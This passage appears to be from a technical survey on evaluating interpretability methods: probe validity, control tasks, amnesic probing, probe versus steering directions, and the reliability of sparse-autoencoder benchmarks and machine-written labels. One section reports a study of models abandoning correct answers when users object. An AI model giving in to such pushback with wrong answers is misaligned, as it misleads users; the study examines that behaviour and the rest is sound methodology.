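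Cai and colleagues tested how people judge answers, not how they judge the faithfulness of explanations. But their judges could have checked each answer against the image in front of them, whereas a judge who rates an explanation without access to the model's internals has nothing comparable to check it against.

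## What does agreement with a probe establish?

Agreement with a probe does not establish that the model uses a property, because even an accurate probe may read a property that the model does not use. The best direction for reading a property also usually differs from the direction in which the property moves the activations. Probes are still attractive references for other interpretability methods because they work on the model's own activations, whereas human raters see only the explanation. A probe's accuracy is easy to measure on new texts, and its weight vector $w$ is easy to compare with other directions. For example, a high cosine similarity between $w$ and a steering vector suggests that the two methods have found the same thing. Some benchmarks for SAEs also rely on comparisons with probes.

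### What high accuracy shows

A probe can be accurate partly because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

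| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorised much of it, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

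Control tasks attribute accuracy on random tags to the probe, but a probe can only look up a word's tag if the activations reveal which word it is. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which introduces a method that obtains the labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags and ranked worst in the comparison on selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations, so memorisation adds bits even when it succeeds.

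Researchers still use control tasks and now often adapt them to the data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels for a parity task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%, so memorisation cannot explain their success. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a state's position in a chain of reasoning already helps to predict its label, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

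Even a selective probe may detect only a correlate of the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that may be detecting word frequency. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore distinguishes three grades of claim. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers change the inputs in relevant ways. It is steerable if moving the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would on the changed input. Agreement with a probe cannot support a stronger claim than the probe does, so a method that matches a weakly decodable property may have matched a correlate.

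### Removing what the probe finds

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, edited the activations to remove the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

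Deleting directions can hurt a model whatever they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a further control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

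| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can tell fairly well where phrases start, but removing this information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use it only in earlier layers. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing a property hurt predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

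This test uses probes to choose what to delete and to confirm that it is gone. It isn't circular, because the outcome is BERT's word predictions, which don't depend on any probe. But the test was blunt, because for the 45 tags it deleted 585 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. Deleting 765 directions for the 45 tags left BERT with 14.6% accuracy, but deleting 765 random directions left it with 4.9%. The same thing happened for grammatical relations between words, so for two of the three properties the result was no evidence that BERT used them.

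They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per tag, running from the average activation of all other words to the average for words with that tag. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when 45 random directions were deleted. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech, but to depend on it much less than the original 12.3% suggested. Deleting the 45 directions between averages brought a linear probe close to guessing, while the procedure based on probe weights had needed to delete hundreds.

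### Why reading and change have different directions

Directions between averages differ from probe weights for a reason that two coordinates are enough to show. Suppose a layer represents each review by

$$h_1 = z + n, \qquad h_2 = n,$$

where $z$ is the sentiment, $+1$ for positive reviews and $-1$ for negative ones, and $n$ is something unrelated, such as how formal the writing is. Let $n$ average zero among both positive and negative reviews. The probe $w = (1, -1)$ then reads the sentiment perfectly:

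$$w \cdot h = (z + n) - n = z.$$

The average activation is $(1, 0)$ for positive reviews and $(-1, 0)$ for negative ones. A change in sentiment therefore moves the activations along $(1, 0)$, and the cosine similarity between this direction and the probe is

$$\frac{(1,-1)\cdot(1,0)}{\sqrt{2}\times 1} \approx 0.71,$$

an angle of 45 degrees. Neither direction is wrong. The second coordinate says nothing about sentiment, but the probe gives it as much weight as the first because it needs it to subtract $n$.

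The angle can be much larger. If $h_1 = z + kn$, the perfect probe is $(1, -k)$ and the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which is 0.32 for $k = 3$ and 0.10 for $k = 10$.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one sensor that records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. In the paper's second example, the best classifier gives the sensor with no signal twice as much weight as the sensor with the signal. A surgeon who used a classifier's weights as a map of the brain could therefore cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a filter and the direction of change a pattern.

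In general, let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the activations within a class. If both classes are normally distributed with this covariance, the best linear probe is the Fisher discriminant,

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

The inverse reduces the weight on directions with a lot of irrelevant variation. The probe and the mean difference coincide only in special cases, for example when the irrelevant variation is equally large in every direction. To get from the filter back to the pattern, a researcher multiplies the probe by the covariance of all the activations, $\Sigma_h$. In the two-coordinate example, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and a variance of $s^2$ for $n$, this gives

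$$\Sigma_h w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+s^2 & s^2 \\ s^2 & s^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A low cosine with a probe need not count against a method. If the method looks for the direction of change, as a difference of means does, it and the probe can both be correct and still have a cosine of 0.3. The researcher should convert the probe's weights $w$ into a pattern, $\Sigma_h w$, before comparing the two, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the activations. Even then, a high cosine may be uninformative. For a Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma_h w$ is proportional to the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ by algebra, so agreement between them on the same data would mostly confirm that the code is correct.

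### Probing and steering at the same side effect

The two-coordinate example does not show which direction steers better, because that depends on how later layers use the activations. If they compute $h_1 - h_2$, a push of length 1 along $(1, 0)$ raises $z$ by 1 and does not change $n$. The same push along the probe raises $z$ by 1.41 but also lowers $n$ by 0.71, so the review becomes more positive and less formal. A fair comparison has to account for such side effects. If later layers use only $h_1$, the push along $(1, 0)$ has the larger effect.

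Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made such a comparison along a continuous family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction adjusted for covariance, like the Fisher discriminant, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the direction is $(s^2 + \lambda,\, -s^2)$, which turns from $(1, -1)$ towards $(1, 0)$ as $\lambda$ grows. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the example $\tau = s^2$, so $\lambda = \tau$ gives the direction $(2, -1)$.

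The researchers used each direction as a probe and also steered with it by adding it to the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured the side effect of steering as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences, and compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. For truthfulness, they tested whether steering made the true answer to a question more likely relative to the best false one, and for sentiment, whether it made positive words more likely after part of a Yelp review.

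Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions lay at least as far towards the mean difference as the best probing directions in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

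The difference matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. Ranking steering vectors by their similarity to the best probe would have placed the mean difference, one of the best vectors, near the bottom, because its cosine with directions at the probe end of the family was only 0.25 to 0.46.

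For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect. This may be partly because the probes and the steering used different texts. When both used the same texts, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect on sentiment. But on truthfulness in Gemma, that direction's relative effect rose from 64% to 130%, because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. The general order held in all six combinations with matched texts, but the best steering direction depends on details of the set-up.

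These directions come from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that trained probes may behave differently. An equal side effect on neutral sentences also doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task. But a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that results on Waterbirds, an image dataset, improved steadily as the direction used to specify a concept moved from the filter to the pattern.

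The difference between reading activations and changing them also affects comparisons between models. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, and the maps may account for some of the loss. Still, comparing probes may make two models look more alike than comparing steering effects would.

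### Accurate probes that change nothing

A low cosine can also mean that the probe is the worse guide. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by linear regression. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on a direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activations along $v$ and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is their variance along $v$, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, even a chance one. With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariance, which for a yes-or-no label points along the mean difference.

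Researchers trained probes to read people's years of birth from the activations of Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they took the activation for one person, replaced its component along that direction with the component from another person's activation, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search, which learns its direction from such swaps.

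| Direction | Reading error | Error after the swap | Angle to the direction learned from swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with the best penalty for swaps | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error without any swap is 13.7, so the probe that fitted the data best had no useful effect on the model. Its reading error rose sharply on new examples, which would have warned a careful researcher. There was no such warning in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, where the probe without a penalty read new examples more accurately than the penalised one. Emneby and colleagues changed the transformer's activations so that the probe's reading moved exactly as intended, but the transformer's output barely changed. Anyone who had checked the intervention with the same probe would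 have recorded a complete success.

Distributed alignment search trains on swaps, and Emneby and colleagues also used swaps to choose the probe's penalty, so neither method's success on swaps is surprising on its own. But the team fitted each of the dozen or so candidate probes only to read the target, so it is informative that one of them came within 26.3° of a direction learned purely from interventions.

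The cosine similarity between their weight vectors is a poor way to compare two reading methods. Weight on a direction along which the activations hardly vary can rotate the weight vector a lot but has little effect on the readings. Correlating the two methods' readings on the same texts avoids this problem, though the readings may agree even if they measure something the model doesn't use.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar ambiguity in a logistic probe for whether a model would answer "True" or "False". Its training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried. But as the penalty grew, the Jaccard overlap between the 30 SAE units with the largest weights and those from the unpenalised probe fell from 0.62 to 0.07. A method could therefore agree with the probe at one penalty and disagree with it at another, even though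 training accuracy barely changed.

### Which features matter to both probe and model?

Tiwari and colleagues therefore used a different truth direction, which has no such setting, for their main experiment. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly. They computed the direction by regressing the activations on whether each statement was true, which makes it a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense. So the filter problem from the two-coordinate example is not the main explanation for their results.

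An SAE with 16,384 units was used to break down the activations, and the units were ranked in two ways. The first ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the direction that unit $i$ adds to the activation when it fires. The second used the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each unit's activity. The top 100 units in each ranking had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 units best aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

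Next, they removed units and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 units near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing units that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random units flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time. When they ranked the units on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference between shared and probe-only units was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

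A comparison of sets of equal size, averaged over five runs, complicates the picture:

| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 units chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 units near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 units best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 units with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
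| 16 random units | 0.8% |

The gradient ranking did no better on its own than the probe ranking. The 12% overlap is therefore a disagreement between two weak rankings, and it would be a mistake to treat the gradient ranking as the list of units the model really uses. The best set of 16 units came from the probe. Tiwari and colleagues chose the units that contributed most to the probe's reading, which takes into account how strongly each unit fires, and used no information about the model's answers. The experiment is evidence against reading a probe's weights as a list of causes, although the probe's direction clearly affected the answers.

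The check also relies on other interpretability methods. The SAE determines which units exist and what removing one means, so if it divides up a concept badly, the error affects both rankings and the removals. Its reconstructions are also imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations. The flipped answers are an independent observation, but they were lopsided. In one test on 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Removing evidence that a statement is true should produce this pattern, but a general push towards "False" would look much the same. The results also come from a single SAE and one layer of one model.

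### Do stronger probes predict larger effects?

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, report evidence that a probe's accuracy can indicate what a model uses, although it has been a poor guide so far. They asked eight models factual questions and then objected to the correct answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between the times it gave in and the times it held firm on the same question to get a direction. They required this direction to tell the two apart with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions. Then they removed the direction from three of the models and measured how often each still switched to a wrong answer.

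| Model | AUROC | Change in switches to a wrong answer, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, reducing the switches by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, a result that many papers would report as a discovery, but removing it had no detectable effect.

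Three models are weak evidence for this conclusion. The effects do not rise steadily with AUROC, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B is wide enough to include the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes that effect, but the model comes from a different family, so factors other than the quality of the direction could explain the difference. A threshold near 0.70 is unlikely to hold in general. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the mean difference steered all three models, although its AUROC was sometimes as low as 0.60. However, they measured shifts in the models' preferences, which are easier to produce than changed answers.

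The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction within a model and found that the most accurate one was not the best for steering. Aamir and Bin Adil always used the mean difference as the direction and varied the model. A concept that separates the activations more clearly along its own mean difference may well matter more to the model, even if a more accurate probe for it would use a different direction. The direction in Qwen2.5-14B passed the threshold with an AUROC of 0.720, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the planned test of removing it to stay within their budget. They predict that removing it will have no effect.

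## What do the scores given to sparse autoencoders and machine-written labels measure?

Most scores for SAEs measure how well single units match concepts that people or language models can name, and few depend on what the model being studied does with those units. Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers rely on these scores to decide which SAE designs to build on. Some tests use a probe as the reference, although a probe can read information that the model ignores. Others compare a written label with the activity of the unit it describes.

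### How SAEBench scores an SAE

The standard suite of tests is SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its scores:

| Test | What researchers do | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a probe on the few units that best separate a labelled concept (5 datasets) | The probe's accuracy on human labels |
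| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets and a more careful fit | The probe's accuracy on human labels |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove the units behind a probe's bias | How much fairer the probe becomes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the units that matter most to one probe | Damage to that probe minus damage to others |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model label units | How well the labels predict when the units fire |
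| RAVEL | Change units to alter one fact about a thing | The model's own answers |

Sparse probing starts from labelled texts, such as biographies of doctors and of people in other jobs. Researchers pick the one, two or five units whose average activity differs most between the two groups, train a logistic regression on those units alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy means that a few units encode the concept. The human labels are the standard of comparison, and the probe is only used to measure how well the units predict them.

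In SCR, the probe itself is the reference. Suppose that every doctor in the training texts is a man and everyone else is a woman. A probe trained to recognise doctors can then succeed by reading gender. Researchers find the units most associated with gender, usually ten, set them to zero, and test the probe on texts where profession and gender are unrelated. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

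where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced texts. If the accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the fair probe reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses one probe for each of four professions. Researchers remove the units whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the "doctor" probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.17. The "doctor" probe's drop is large partly because researchers chose the units to produce it, so the more informative part of the test is whether the other probes stay accurate.

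The language model produces no output after the removal in either SCR or TPP, so an SAE can do well by isolating information that the model never uses. RAVEL avoids this problem by measuring the model's output. For example, researchers replace some of the unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

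Chanin also found that some tests don't detect damage to an SAE's decoder. An SAE's encoder determines when each unit fires, and its decoder holds the direction that each unit adds to the rebuilt activation. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that the directions no longer matched the units. RAVEL's score for clean edits fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. But sparse probing stayed at 0.86, sae-probes at 0.88 and the label score at 0.79. Those three tests use only the encoder, so an SAE could score just as well on them and still be useless for steering.

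### How language models label a unit and check the label

Automated interpretability has four steps:

1. Researchers run the SAE on a large amount of text and collect the passages where a unit fires most strongly.
2. A language model, called the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short label, such as "praise for an actor".
3. A second language model, the scorer, receives the label and some new passages and predicts where the unit fires.
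4. Researchers compare the predictions with the unit's actual activity.

SAEBench repeats this for 1,000 randomly chosen units and averages the results. The scorer's task in the third step varies. In detection, the scorer predicts which passages make the unit fire. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and classifies the marked words as fitting the label or not. In simulation, it predicts the unit's activity word by word, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.

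The last step compares the prediction with an observation, so the two language models cannot produce a high score just by agreeing with each other. A label can still predict a unit's activity without naming what the unit responds to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested each label on 50 passages that made the unit fire and 50 random ones that did not. Few random passages from the web are about films, so for a unit that fires on praise for actors, the label "film reviews" would probably score almost as well as the right label. A label that predicts when a unit fires also does not show how the unit affects the model's output.

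Averaging over units raises a further problem, because an average that counts thousands of units equally barely reflects the ones that matter most. In the SAEs examined in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the ten units that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The units that contributed most were also harder to interpret than the rest.

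### SAEs on random networks

A null model is a randomised or untrained stand-in on which a sound method should find nothing, or clearly less. The 2018 saliency-map test used networks with random weights as null models, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. One version kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and another randomised those too. They also used the models before any training.

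For each version, they trained new SAEs, had a language model label 100 units per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were close to chance only in a control where the same word received a new random embedding each time it appeared. But random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks.

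A random network can produce units that are easy to label because its input already has structure. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may find them almost as easily after the layer as before it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser.

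The units in trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. It stayed low in random models, meaning that most units there responded to only one or a few words. A label such as "the word 'bank'" can be correct for such a unit and earn a high score.

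### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. They report that these partly random SAEs match fully trained ones:

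| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (accuracy of labels) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The results for editing and reconstruction come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a unit's random starting direction, its final direction can be

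$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a unit can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that has nothing to do with its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that has moved this far towards a real feature may well be good enough for an edit.

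The versions with a completely fixed part did worse. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance, and their editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.62 with a fixed decoder and 0.63 with a fixed encoder. For labels and probing, the fixed encoder is the fairer null model, because Chanin's shuffled decoder shows that these tests don't depend on the decoder. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the units had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. Probing scores fell much less, from 0.70 to 0.65 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that for almost any concept, some units in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match it by chance.

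Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, noticed the same effect of dictionary size in SAEs for image models. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The existing metrics they tried did not reliably separate trained from untrained SAEs, but their own matching score did. A test using pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, also separated them reliably. Both measures still give higher scores to units that match concepts chosen by people, so an SAE could score lower for a feature that the model uses but nobody annotated.

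A high score proves less when a null model scores about as high. If 90% of SAEs on trained networks and 85% of those on random networks pass some threshold, the likelihood ratio for passing is only 1.06, so passing is almost no evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Similar scores don't show that SAEs on trained networks find nothing, and neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues conclude that they do. Two SAEs can have the same average score but very different units, as the measurements of word spread showed. The labels for a random network can also be accurate, because its activations carry information about which word is present.

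Whether the scores tie depends on how much of the SAE is random. Chanin tested one with a random encoder and decoder and the usual number of active units. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing and 0.69 for its labels, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for the original. Those gaps are much larger than the noise, but someone who saw only the 0.74 might mistake the random SAE for a weak but working one.

### Testing the scores on a known dictionary

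A null model can reveal that a score is too generous, but ranking good SAEs correctly is a harder task. To test this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark that Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built around 16,384 known features. Each feature has a random direction $d_i$. To make an activation, the program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength $c_i$, and adds them up with a constant $b$:

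$$x = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

Some features are far more common than others. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is active. For example, "poodle" might require "dog".

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 units, enough for roughly the 4,096 most common features. Because the true features were known, Chanin could measure quality directly in two ways. Direction accuracy pairs each unit with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. Firing accuracy is the F1 score for whether a unit fires exactly when its best-matching feature is active. Chanin then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and calculated how well the tests' scores ranked the SAEs.

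| Test | Units used or removed | Rank correlation with direction accuracy | Rank correlation with firing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAEs to cover | 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
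| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing followed direction accuracy fairly well, but it is too easy. With 16 units, almost all trained SAEs identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its usual setting of ten units, TPP scores were unrelated to direction accuracy, and SAEs with better firing accuracy tended to score lower. TPP scores were more closely related to direction accuracy when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no units for, although a sound test should have shown no relation in that case.

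SCR looks acceptable at ten units, with a correlation of +0.65. But Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE, whose units have exactly the right directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At 50 units or more, better SAEs tended to score lower. This may be because SCR always removes a fixed number of units. A perfect SAE uses only one or two units for the unwanted attribute, so removing most of the others doesn't help, and some may carry information that the probe needs.

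These results depend on the artificial data. The activations were built as sums of fixed directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so a real model that breaks this assumption could give different results. The correlation for SCR ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin made moderate changes to the artificial model. Chanin couldn't test label scores or RAVEL this way because the artificial activations come without text or a language model.

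The two worst tests, SCR and TPP, also failed on a real model. Chanin scored four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B at 28 points during training. With 500 units removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. With only ten units removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

### Agreement between the scores

If the scores all measured quality, they should rank SAEs in a similar order. Chanin checked this on two sets of four SAEs, leaving out scores that were mostly noise. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 in the first set, which combined two quite different designs with two levels of sparsity. It was 0.08 in the second set, which contained four variants of one design. Even two settings of the same test, sparse probing with one unit and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4.

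The scores agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different, but hardly at all when the SAEs differed by the small design changes that researchers usually want to compare. The 0.44 figure is also weaker support than it looks, because some of the pairs are versions of the same test that share data and procedure.

Noise explains part of the disagreement. Chanin trained each of the four variants three times with different random seeds. Most scores depended more on the seed and on when they were measured than on the variant, and only 7 of 34 clearly distinguished the variants. On SCR, TPP and several others, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

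Four of the seven scores measured reconstruction, and none of the other scores separated the SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error did. But SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error, and they can reconstruct well without finding the right features. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

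The remaining three were RAVEL's score for clean edits and two settings of sae-probes, the larger probing suite. Chanin judged sae-probes the most reliable test in the audit. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, its results varied by only 0.2%, so a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs is meaningful, whereas SCR with 500 units needs a difference of 0.086. The suite also distinguished the four very different SAEs throughout training, though it had trouble with the similar ones. Chanin attributes its success to using 113 datasets instead of 5 and to choosing each probe's penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data.

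This verdict is more about reliability than validity. The artificial benchmark supports the general idea of sparse probing, but sae-probes was one of the tests that failed to detect the shuffled decoder. The test can consistently show which of two SAEs concentrates human concepts in fewer units, but the model may not use those concepts.

### Scoring a label without reading it

A high label score should mean that the label helped, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the test passages often reveal the answer without it. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE units and their labels, stores the results of fuzzing tests. For units from GPT-2 small, each passage that makes a unit fire is 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the strongest activity is usually exactly in the middle. The marks therefore almost always include the ninth token in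 these passages, whereas they almost never include it in passages where the unit doesn't fire.

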